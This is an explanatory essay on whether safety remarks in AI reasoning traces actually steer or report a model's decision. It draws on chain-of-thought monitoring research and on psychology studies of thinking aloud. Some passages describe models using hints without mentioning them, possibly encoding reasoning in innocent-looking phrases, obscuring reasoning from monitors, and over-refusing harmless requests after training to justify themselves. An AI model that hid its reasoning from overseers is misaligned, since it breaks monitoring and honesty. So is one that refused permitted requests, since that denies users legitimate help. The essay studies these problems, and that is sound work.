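# Genuine and performed safety reflection in the reasoning traces of AI models

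## What is a safety reflection, and what would make it genuine?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Special markers separate the trace from the final answer. When a request touches on something dangerous or illegal, the trace often contains remarks such as "Wait, this could be harmful, I should reconsider." A safety reflection is a passage like this one, which questions or corrects the model's course on grounds of harm, policy or ethics. It reads like a person having second thoughts, but the model might have refused or complied without it. In that case, the remark may be no more than the sort of sentence that usually appears at that point in such a text.

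### How a reasoning model produces its trace

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and feeds the whole sequence back in. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

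*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*₀ is the user's input, *M* is the model and ⊕ means "append". The loop produces the trace first and the final answer afterwards, by the same mechanism. Because each draw is partly random, the same request can lead to different traces and sometimes to different answers.

To produce each token, the model converts the tokens so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer yields probabilities for the next token. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so if an early layer needs a result that a late layer has computed, the model has to write a token and read it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the trace as working memory, which a Transformer (the design behind nearly all leading models) has to use once a task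 takes enough sequential steps. Shorter tasks, which could well include recognising a plainly harmful request, don't require the model to write out its reasoning, though it may still do so from habit.

Levy and colleagues offer an analogy in which a person works on a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory vanishes every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would have to rely on the board because they have nothing else. They would also do some calculations in their head and write only the result, perhaps in abbreviations, so a visitor reading the board could easily misunderstand how they reached the solution. Real models store earlier activations to save time, but they could recompute everything in that store from the tokens.

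Every word in the trace is an input to the words after it, so a sentence like "Wait, could this be misused?" could change what follows, whatever caused the model to write it. It may also come too late to matter. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without a trace must decide whether to refuse by the time it starts its answer, while a reasoning model could decide before the trace begins, at any point during it, or as it moves from the trace to the answer.

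### An invented example

The trace below is invented. A user says that their mother has dementia and keeps wandering off, and asks how to set up her phone to share its location without her noticing. The request is borderline because it could come from a worried carer or from someone stalking a former partner.

> 1. The user wants to see where their mother's phone is without her noticing.
> 2. Most phones have location sharing built in, so I can list the steps and explain how to hide the notifications.
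> 3. Wait, could this be misused?
> 4. The same steps would let someone track a partner without their consent, and nothing here shows that the phone is the mother's.
> 5. I should not explain how to hide the tracking.

The final answer then declines to help with hidden tracking.

The wording can't establish that the model was about to help, noticed a risk and reversed, even though it reads that way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives two self-checks from one mathematical trace that look equally important, but only one changed the probability of the model's eventual answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94%.

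### Two ways of being genuine

A reflection is a *working step* if its presence changes the probabilities of the possible final answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from request to answer, one through the trace and one around it. If everything that affects the answer takes the second route, the trace can be fluent and agree fully with the answer without influencing it.

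A reflection is a *true report* if it correctly describes a change or an uncertainty in the model's internal state. Sentence 3 implies that the model was going to help until something made it unsure. If the activations show that uncertainty at that point, the sentence is true, even if removing it would not change the outcome.

A reflection is genuine if it has either property and performed if it has neither. A reflection can have either property without the other. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the text of a trace can affect behaviour without explaining the model's internals. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that reasoning written after a model has fixed its conclusion may still be faithful.

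The table applies this to sentence 3 of the invented trace. Its numbers, also invented, are refusal rates. A refusal rate is the share of final answers that are refusals when the model continues freely many times from the same *prefix* (the trace up to a chosen point).

| | True report | Not a true report |
|---|---|---|
| **Working step** | The activations point weakly towards helping, with signs of doubt. The refusal rate is 0.40 before sentence 3 and 0.85 after it. | The activations point firmly towards helping. Sentence 3 appears by a rare draw, and the later sentences build on it. The refusal rate goes from 0.03 to 0.60. |
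| **Not a working step** | The activations waver between helping and refusing, and go on wavering. The refusal rate is 0.50 before and after. | The activations pointed to refusal before the trace began. The refusal rate is 0.98 before and after. This is a performed reflection. |

The case at the upper right is the odd one, because there the sentence creates a doubt instead of reporting one. Simple arithmetic limits how often this can happen. The refusal rate at a prefix is the average of the refusal rates after all the sentences the model might write next, each weighted by its probability. If the rate is 0.03, and sentence 3 would lift it to 0.60, the model can write sentence 3 at that point in at most one continuation out of twenty, since 0.05 × 0.60 is already 0.03. A model can talk itself out of a nearly settled course, but only seldom. (A researcher who inserts the sentence by hand is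 free of this limit.)

In the performed case, sentences 2 and 3 are both empty. The model states a plan to help in sentence 2 that it had almost no chance of carrying out, so the change of course exists only in the text.

The size of the change in the odds required for a working step is a matter of convention. Du and colleagues require a shift of more than 0.1 in the probability of an outcome, with at least 95% confidence. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, require a statistically significant shift in the refusal rate, and call passages that fail this test "performative". Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use the same word when a model's text continues as if the question were open, although its activations already show strong confidence in an answer. The word therefore describes a lack of effect in the first paper and an inaccurate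 report of the model's confidence in the second. A passage in the table's lower left cell would be performative for Ri and colleagues, but it involves no hidden confidence of the kind that Boppana and colleagues look for.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reason sentence 4 gives for changing course is that nothing shows the phone belongs to the mother. Even if sentences 3 to 5 did change the answer and the activations did shift, the decision might have been caused by something else, such as the words "without her noticing", which could have led to a refusal whoever owned the phone.

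One way to test whether a model's stated reason affects its decision is to supply the fact it says is missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to pick one of several candidates and explain what was wrong with another. Rastogi then added the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and asked again, using an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control. The results were mixed. For the invented trace, the experimenter would add a line to the request establishing that the phone is the mother's and see whether the refusals stop. As a control, the experimenter would add an equally long line about the weather instead, to check whether any extra text has the same effect.

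A hidden second factor can still influence a model's answer when the model needs its trace to reach that answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, illustrate this with a medical diagnosis. A model may need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can reach the diagnosis. The patient's age can then affect the diagnosis in a single round of computation at the end, without ever appearing in the text. Likewise, a model might need several sentences to work out what a request involves, but never mention the factor that finally makes it refuse.

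A genuine reflection can still be mistaken. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a trace may show what the model relied on and still be incorrect. If the user in the example is a carer with a vulnerable parent, the model reached the wrong conclusion even though it genuinely reflected.

### Performing is not the same as deceiving

A reflection can be performed without an actor or an audience, although the word "performed" suggests both. A model can write "Wait" simply because the word is likely at that point in that kind of text. This isn't deception, which requires trying to give someone a false belief.

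Developers train reasoning models mostly by rewarding the final answer. Boppana and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers cooperate by being relevant, truthful, brief and clear. They argue that the model is not a cooperative speaker, even if the person or program reading its trace is a cooperative listener. Rewarding good answers tends to keep a trace on topic and free of blatant falsehood, since irrelevant or false steps would make the answer worse. But it does little to train the model to disclose early on that the answer is already fixed, or to stop writing once it is. People can also give sincere accounts of their own thinking that don't match it.

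Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that a model uses a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something unrelated to its English meaning. The phrase could then be a working step in the model's reasoning and still mislead every human reader, without any intent to mislead. Korbak and colleagues warn that more advanced models may also come to obscure their reasoning on purpose, but an idle "Wait" doesn't establish deliberate concealment, which takes separate evidence.

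### Why it matters to people who read traces

Doubts about traces predate today's reasoning models. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and planted mistakes in them, and found that models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. That same year, Turpin and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. The AI company Anthropic repeated this test in 2025 on newer models, which often used the hint without mentioning it.

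Developers still read traces, often using a second model, because traces can reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, the model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with previous models.

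The two kinds of genuineness have different uses for someone judging a model's safety. A working step that turns the model away from harm is a safeguard, and a change in training or prompting that removes it may let the harm through. A reader can learn from a true report that the model was close to deciding differently on this request, and that a slightly different wording might get a different answer. A performed reflection provides neither the safeguard nor the information, though it looks just as reassuring. Korbak and colleagues caution against a false sense of safety from traces that look benign, and a trace full of conscientious remarks is especially likely to create one. But a reader who dismisses every such remark as performance will miss real warnings.

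### The tools

Researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. In work on refusals, that property is usually whether the model will refuse. Given the activations at the end of sentence 2, a probe might put the chance of a refusal at 90% even though the model has just written that it plans to help. This would show that the activations contain information about the coming answer, but not that the model uses it.

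Other methods examine only the model's outputs. A *forced answer* is what the model gives when the experimenter cuts the trace short and makes it answer immediately. In *resampling*, the experimenter generates many continuations from the same prefix and examines the distribution of outcomes. Both can yield a refusal rate, and the two rates can differ greatly. Suppose that after sentence 2 the model refuses in only 5 of 100 forced answers, but in 80 of 100 free continuations, because it nearly always goes on to raise the question of misuse. The reflection then looks decisive when measured by forced answers, but free continuations suggest that it adds little, since the model would probably have written something similar anyway. Ri and colleagues cut the trace and sample final answers, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model rewrite the rest of the trace, so their numbers don't measure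 quite the same thing.

Ri and colleagues call a prefix *locked* when its refusal rate is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. All such rates are estimates, and when the true rate is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05 with 100 samples and about 0.16 with 10, which is enough to hide a modest effect or make one appear where none exists.

Experimenters can also swap one sentence for another, but the origin of the new sentence matters. Macar and colleagues distinguish *on-policy* replacements, which the model generated from the same prefix, from *off-policy* ones, which someone wrote by hand or took from a different context. A model may ignore or overrule an off-policy sentence because it doesn't fit, and the experimenter could then wrongly conclude that sentences with similar content have no influence.

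Two error rates measure how well a model decides what to refuse. *Harmful compliance* is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, and *over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refused everything would have 0% harmful compliance but 100% over-refusal, so more refusals after a reflection are not necessarily an improvement.

Researchers usually report probe results as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen case that ended in compliance. If two refusals score 0.9 and 0.4, and two compliances score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs of a refusal and a compliance are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends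 only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still give badly wrong probabilities.

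## When does thinking aloud report thinking?

Psychologists asked a similar question about people long before reasoning models existed. Someone who mutters "no, wait" over a puzzle may be voicing a doubt or just saying what people say at such moments. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour, even when they explain it fluently. Three years later, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied with a theory of when a spoken record of thinking can be trusted.

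### Explaining one's own behaviour

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects experiments in which people failed to report something that had influenced them. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings on a table and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

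They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually put one of the cords in motion, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had seen a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

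Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than looking back at their own thinking. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other women, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings.

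For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the facts, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports correlated only weakly with the true effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). On all four qualities the reports closely resembled the guesses, and they were accurate only where the guesses were. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

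This standard is hard for a model's trace to meet. In the invented trace about the mother's phone, the model says it won't help because nothing shows whose phone it is. Anyone who read the request could have suggested that reason, so even if it were the real one, the sentence alone wouldn't show that the model had any access to its own decision.

Critics reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. They also accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached, which is what Ericsson and Simon's theory is about.

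### Ericsson and Simon's reply

A person can keep only a few items in short-term memory at once, perhaps four. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that someone who thinks aloud puts some of these items into words. A person multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might say "carry the three" and "three fifteen" because they need to remember those numbers. They couldn't say how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35, since long-term memory supplies only the answer. Recognising a face leaves no intermediate steps to report either. Other skills become automatic with practice, so an expert may have less to say about a task than a beginner.

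Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, people say something that is already in words, such as a number they are repeating to themselves. At Level 2, they put something else they are attending to, such as a mental image, into words. At Level 3, they do extra thinking to produce the report. For example, a driver who has to name every hazard must keep checking whether what they see counts as one, and a person who has to justify each decision must come up with reasons. The theory predicts that Level 1 leaves thinking unchanged and that Level 2 may slow it down. Level 3 may change its course, because people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

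Most of the experiments they reviewed fit these predictions. In a study by Karpf (1973), participants who thought aloud (40 people) solved about as many problems as those who worked in silence (20 people), but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, and had some participants give a reason for every move. Those participants found shorter solutions and did much better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found the same benefit when people gave their reasons silently, which suggests that the benefit comes from looking for a reason rather than from speaking.

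Recalling one's thoughts afterwards brings different problems. A few seconds of other mental work can erase the contents of short-term memory. The person then has to search long-term memory, and may retrieve something similar but wrong or fill gaps by inference.

Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson's findings are what their own theory would predict. Many of the questions in those studies invited guesswork. In one, an interviewer told participants that they had accepted stronger electric shocks than average, and asked them why. They had not been comparing themselves with the average while taking the shocks, so they had no such comparison to remember. Other questions asked how people would have reacted in different circumstances, or came too late. Even Maier's results look different in more detail: everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the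 hint. Only people who described a single step left it out. (Whether solutions ever do arrive in a single step is a separate dispute.)

People's reports of what they are about to do can match their actions almost perfectly. Dulany and O'Connell (1963) had people state a rule and then sort a card, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would.

### The conditions for a valid report

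Ericsson and Simon don't set out their conditions in one place, but they amount to the following:

1. The person was attending to the information while doing the task.
2. The information was already in words, or was easy to put into words.
3. The person reports it during the task or immediately afterwards.
4. The experimenter asks for thoughts as they come, and not for reasons, explanations or thoughts of a particular kind.
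5. The report is about one particular occasion, and not about how the person usually does such tasks or would do them in other circumstances.
6. The person concentrates on the task and not on a listener.

The last condition is clearest in Ericsson and Simon's later advice to experimenters. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends warm-up exercises because people, especially students, tend to explain themselves to whoever is in the room. Under good conditions, people speak in fragments ("carry the 2", "fourteen", "let's see") and rarely correct their slips. *Protocol Analysis as a Tool for Behavior Analysis* (Austin and Delaney, 1998) warns researchers against asking people to reflect on the causes of their behaviour.

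Even a report that meets all six conditions will be incomplete. People fall silent when a task becomes difficult, which is often when an experimenter would most like to hear from them, so an omission is weak evidence of what they were thinking. A specific, unprompted remark is fairly good evidence. An experimenter learns more from someone volunteering that they are trying to free the bottom disk first than from a "yes" to the question "Were you trying to free the bottom disk?"

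### Reactivity and veridicality

A verbal report can fail by changing the thinking it reports (high *reactivity*) or by misdescribing the thinking that took place (low *veridicality*). Someone who has to justify every move in a puzzle may solve it differently and still describe the new approach accurately. If they instead describe their solution an hour later, the report can't change how they solved the puzzle, but it may well be wrong.

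These properties roughly match the two ways a model's reflection can be genuine. Reflection that serves as a working step in the model's reasoning resembles a reactive report, and reflection that truly reports the reasoning is a veridical one.

Ericsson and Simon's theory could become circular. They suggest that if speaking changes how well people do a task, this is a clue to how they were doing it. But if researchers decide only afterwards which tasks met the theory's conditions, no result can count against it. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, avoided this by working out in advance what the theory implied for each of four tasks. Each of their 24 participants did all four tasks, speaking during some and staying silent or reporting afterwards in others.

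| Task | What the theory implied | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving anagrams | Accuracy should not change | No significant change | 14.2 s, 20.4 s |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | Accuracy should not change | 20 percentage points higher | 33.8 s, 41.2 s |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | Speaking might interfere with memory | 14 percentage points lower | 14.8 s, 15.9 s |
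| Raven's matrices (completing a visual pattern) | Putting images into words might interfere | No significant change | 35.8 s, 38.4 s |

The theory failed most clearly on the gambles. The numbers were easy to say aloud and people were asked only for their thoughts, yet accuracy rose considerably. Russo and colleagues suggest that people may have taken more care over the tedious multiplication because someone could hear their mistakes. Thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy or time in the visual puzzles, although interference had seemed a risk there.

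Each combination of task and speaking condition had only six participants. All of them had practised every reporting method beforehand, including one that asked for explanations, which could have influenced how they worked later. The experiment shows that a sensible reading of the theory can give the wrong prediction, but one experiment of this size doesn't refute the theory.

People's reports afterwards were worse. When participants could see only their answer, they made 4.6 statements about each visual puzzle, compared with 17.7 when they spoke during the task, apparently because they had forgotten a great deal. When they could see the original problem again, they made 13.3 statements about each addition problem, compared with 10.1 during the task. Russo and colleagues suspect fabrication here, since anyone can look at a sum and describe how it ought to go. They can't prove it, because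 the reports during the task were incomplete too, and there is no perfect record of the thinking to compare either kind of report with. Expecting to report afterwards also changed performance on some tasks.

They conclude that theory can't yet guarantee that a report is valid, so experimenters need to check by including a group that works in silence. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) reports one such check. Average response times on each problem correlated 0.95 between people who thought aloud and people who did not, so mostly the same problems took both groups longest. This is reassuring, but a correlation can't reveal a change that affects every problem equally.

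Comparison with a silent group tests only reactivity. A person could get every sum right, whether thinking aloud or in silence, and still give a false account of how they did it. To test veridicality, researchers need a second source of evidence about the thinking, such as eye movements, and they rarely have a good one.

### What 94 studies found

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. When people only thought aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. It stayed near zero after allowing for other factors, including whether the task was visual. When experimenters asked people to describe or explain what they were doing, performance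 was significantly better than in silence. With either kind of instruction, people tended to work more slowly than in silence.

This strongly supports the distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the pattern appears in the work of many other researchers.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Russo and colleagues found no significant overall difference in accuracy across their four tasks, although one effect was large and positive and another large and negative. In studies of safety reflections, a remark such as "this could be misused" may likewise appear to have no effect on average if it makes refusal more likely for some requests and less likely for others.

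### Why the test for people doesn't carry over

Comparing people who think aloud with a silent group is informative because people can do these tasks without speaking. If both groups do equally well, the speech was a by-product, and a recording of it can serve as a record of the thinking that would have happened anyway. Models have no equivalent of working in silence, because removing the trace also removes part of the computation. If removing it changes the answers, researchers conclude that the trace mattered and often call it genuine for that reason, whereas in a study of people, a difference between the groups would be a reason to distrust the recording.

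Suppose a model refuses 85% of the time when its trace includes "Wait, could this be misused?" and 40% of the time when an experimenter prevents it from writing anything similar. A psychologist would call the remark reactive and hesitate to treat the trace as a record of how the model decides without such remarks. Someone studying traces would call it a working step. If the model instead refuses 85% of the time in both cases, the psychologist would be satisfied that the remark had not disturbed the decision, while Ri and colleagues would call it performative. Neither result establishes whether the model was in any doubt when it wrote the remark.

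A model writing a reasoning trace is more like a person working on paper than a person thinking aloud. Levy and colleagues make a similar comparison to a person at a whiteboard. Ericsson and Simon note that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to improve their thinking, because they can criticise and refine what they have written. If a mathematician does worse without notes, that is no reason to dismiss the notes. But both the notes and a trace might include a few lines written out of habit.

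*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud, along with traces from 15 models working on the same problems. The collection is useful for comparing how people and models approach a problem. But even when a "wait" in a transcript looks identical to one in a trace, the two can relate very differently to the processes that produced them.

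### What would count as attended content in a model?

Ericsson and Simon's theory depends on people reporting what they are attending to, and it isn't obvious what this would mean for a model. Transformers have a component called attention, but it combines information from many earlier tokens at once and isn't a small store of what the model is currently thinking about.

The text of the trace is one candidate for the model's attended content, since it is available to the model and already in words. But if it were the only attended content, a trace could report nothing except itself. Another candidate is everything that a probe can detect in the activations, but this includes too much, since the model may never use some of it.

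When people think aloud, their words come from the same short-term memory that supplies their next step of thinking. The closest equivalent in a model would be an internal state that affects both whether it writes "this could be misused" and whether it refuses. Researchers could look for such a state by altering the model's activations and checking whether the sentence and the refusals change together. They would still need to show that the words describe the state correctly, since a single state could cause both a refusal and an irrelevant remark.

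The theory also gives a reason to expect traces to report thinking more accurately for some requests than for others. A model might recognise a plainly criminal request much as a person recognises a face, without steps it could report. If so, a trace that weighs the arguments for and against helping is more likely to be a reconstruction. The request about the mother's phone takes more working out, so the trace could have more to report.

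### The other conditions

People can most easily report information that is already in words. A model's activations aren't in words, so a model always has to translate to describe its own state, which resembles Level 2. People learn to use "I'm not sure" partly by saying it when they are unsure. Models learn such phrases largely from text about other people's uncertainty, and ordinary training does little to tie the phrases to the model's own uncertainty. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test directly whether natural-language traces are valid, because they can't check them mechanically.

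Timing looks more favourable because the trace comes before the answer. But if a model settles on an answer before writing the first sentence of its trace, the whole trace is closer to an explanation after the fact. The model wouldn't necessarily forget as people do, since its earlier activations can be recovered from the tokens. But it may write a plausible story without using them, much as Russo and colleagues' participants could describe an addition by looking at the sum. When a user asks a model to explain a refusal it has already given, the explanation is always retrospective.

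People also report particular occasions better than general habits. "Tracking tools can enable abuse" would fit thousands of requests, and a model could write it without having considered this one. "Nothing here shows that the phone is the mother's" is about this request, but it may still be a guess. A stricter test would be Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, in which a second model or a person would read only the request and guess which details led to the refusal. If those guesses predicted the effect of changing the details as well as the trace did, the trace would provide no evidence of self-knowledge.

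Finally, people give better reports when they aren't talking to anyone. Many traces read as if written for someone, in full sentences that introduce and justify each step. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue the think-aloud remarks of learners working with a tutoring program, and compared the results with what the learners said next. The paper's subtitle calls the models "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". The model was imitating students, not reporting on its own work, so the result doesn't show that ordinary traces are false. Fluent prose doesn't show that either, since models learn from finished writing and may write that way even when the content matters. But broken sentences and slips are part of what makes a human recording look like unguarded thought, and polished traces lack them.

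### Does safety training ask for explanations?

The remaining condition is that nobody has asked for reasons. Developers can train a model to explain, before it answers, why a request is or isn't acceptable. Like the instruction in the Tower of Hanoi study, this calls for considerations that might not have come up otherwise. Going by the human results, it should change what the model does, quite possibly for the better. A model that has to work out who might be harmed may identify a risk it would have missed. The explanation would then be part of how the model reaches its decision, but a poor guide to how it would have decided without having to explain.

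The comparison is imperfect because such an instruction disturbs a person's ordinary way of doing the task, whereas training changes the model itself. After training, explaining may be how the model handles such requests, with no original way of thinking left for the explanation to misrepresent. An experimenter can compare the model with an earlier version to see what the training changed, or stop it from writing the explanation to see whether the trained model still depends on writing it.

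The written explanation might also be unnecessary. Wilder and Harvey's participants benefited as much from giving reasons silently as from giving them aloud. A model could learn to assess a request internally and write the explanation only because training rewarded it, or it could learn the wording without ever making the assessment. Either model might write the same sentence about a stalker and a phone as a model that needs the written explanation to assess the request.

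Asking for reasons can also favour the choice that is easiest to justify. Ericsson and Simon argue that people who have to explain themselves lean towards orderly strategies that are easier to communicate. This usually helps with puzzles. But when a request is borderline, it is easier to name a possible misuse than to explain why a stranger deserves the benefit of the doubt, so a model that has to give reasons could become more likely to refuse. Its reflections would then be part of how it reached its decision, and they would cause some over-refusal.

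## Does insight arrive suddenly or build up?

In Norman Maier's two-cord experiment, the people who didn't mention the hint were those who described reaching the solution in a single step. Many people describe solving puzzles this way, and psychologists call the experience insight. If insight is as sudden as it feels, "oh, wait" could mark the moment someone's thinking changed, but if it builds up, most of the change may have happened before they speak.

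### A matchstick problem

Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, showed students a false equation in Roman numerals and asked them to make it true by moving one matchstick:

VI = VI + VI

Most people start with the numerals, because numbers are what one normally changes in arithmetic. They turn a VI into a IV, or take a match from one number and add it to another, but nothing works. After a while they may run out of ideas, which psychologists call an *impasse*. The solution is to take the upright match from the plus sign and lay it flat next to the other one, which makes a second equals sign:

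VI = VI = VI

To find this solution, people have to drop two assumptions: that only the numerals can change, and that an equation has only one equals sign. *Restructuring* means replacing an unsuitable way of representing a problem with one that allows a solution. It often comes with an *Aha! experience*, in which the answer seems to come from nowhere, usually with surprise, pleasure and a sense of certainty.

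Of 61 students, 43% solved this problem within five minutes, and 70% solved a similar one that required changing only a numeral (VIII = VI + IV).

### The case for sudden restructuring

The Gestalt psychologists, who began this research in the early twentieth century, thought that restructuring and the Aha! experience happen together. They compared insight to the way a line drawing of a cube seems to flip, so that a different face looks nearest. On this view, working within the wrong representation doesn't bring anyone closer to the answer, so a student who has tried fifty ways of rearranging the numerals is no closer than one who has tried five.

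The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson later proposed that insight comes from changing how we picture a problem, because each change activates different memories. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) illustrates this with a riddle in which a father dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. People know that doctors can be mothers, but the way they picture the scene doesn't bring this to mind. They might add detail to the picture, see part of it differently, or drop something they had assumed was required. The idea of a mother can gradually become more active without the person noticing, until it reaches awareness and the riddle seems to solve itself.

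*Intuition and Insight* classifies Ohlsson's theory as a discontinuity model, because past experience first leads people into a dead end and they have to restructure the problem to get out. But the theory allows for a gradual, unconscious build-up. Ohlsson even suggested that complete solutions only seem to appear suddenly because people can't observe their own thought processes.

### The case for gradual progress

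In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued that there was no evidence for insight as a special process. They used a puzzle in which people have to connect nine dots in a square with a few straight lines, some of which must extend beyond the square. People didn't solve the puzzle as soon as they heard that they could go outside the square, which suggests that the assumption that the lines must stay inside was not the only obstacle. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a puzzle may need other work as well as the insight. Their reply is fair, but it means that ordinary searching can account for much of how people reach the answer.

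Psychologists call Weisberg's position the *business-as-usual* view and the alternative the *special-process* view. In the business-as-usual view, people solve insight problems with the same processes they use for any other problem. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem*, describe a detailed theory of this kind by James MacGregor and colleagues. In this theory, people look a few moves ahead and check whether each move would make enough progress, and a failed attempt gives them a reason to look elsewhere. The business-as-usual view has the advantage of explaining how people get out of an impasse without assuming a process that nobody can observe.

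A third possibility is that progress is gradual but unconscious. Kenneth Bowers and colleagues studied people who couldn't solve word puzzles and found that their wrong guesses were often related in meaning to the right answer. People should be able to describe progress they make through conscious steps, but if the progress is unconscious, they may sincerely say that they were getting nowhere until the answer came.

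### Getting warmer

In 1986 Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate every ten seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) reports that on 78% of the problems people solved correctly, their ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before they had the answer. Ratings tended to climb more gradually before wrong answers, so a growing feeling of closeness was, if anything, a sign of a wrong answer. The difference was far from complete, as *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017) puts the share of solutions with this sudden pattern at 76% for correct ones and 52% for incorrect ones.

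Metcalfe and Wiebe then compared insight puzzles with routine problems. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to work out when they cover half of it (day 59). In their second experiment, students worked on such puzzles and on school algebra, and marked their warmth on a line every 15 seconds. Thirty-nine students gave usable ratings. Warmth rose gradually during algebra, but rose little during the insight puzzles until students found the solution. The difference had a rank correlation of 0.35, which means roughly that for an algebra problem and an insight puzzle solved by the same student, the algebra problem would show the more gradual rise about two times out of three.

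The students also predicted which problems they would solve. Their predictions correlated 0.40 with their results for algebra, but only 0.08 for the insight puzzles. How often the group solved each puzzle was a much better guide to whether a particular student would solve it (0.77). As in Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, someone who knew only how hard other people had found a puzzle could have predicted a student's success better than the student did.

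Hedne and colleagues object that the two sets of problems may differ in other ways, such as difficulty or the number of steps. Metcalfe and Wiebe deliberately chose puzzles that needed little work beyond the key idea, and a problem with one step leaves little room for gradual progress. Metcalfe and Wiebe also proposed defining insight by a sudden rise in warmth. If insight is defined that way, its suddenness can't be counted as a discovery.

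Later researchers avoided the first difficulty by using one type of problem and asking people after each solution whether they had felt an Aha! moment. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, gave 36 people riddles made of three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish". They had to find a fourth word that forms a compound with each, in this case "horse". People rated their warmth from 0 to 4 about every five seconds. Over the last three ratings before a solution, warmth rose by 2.59 points when they felt an Aha! and by 1.43 when they didn't.

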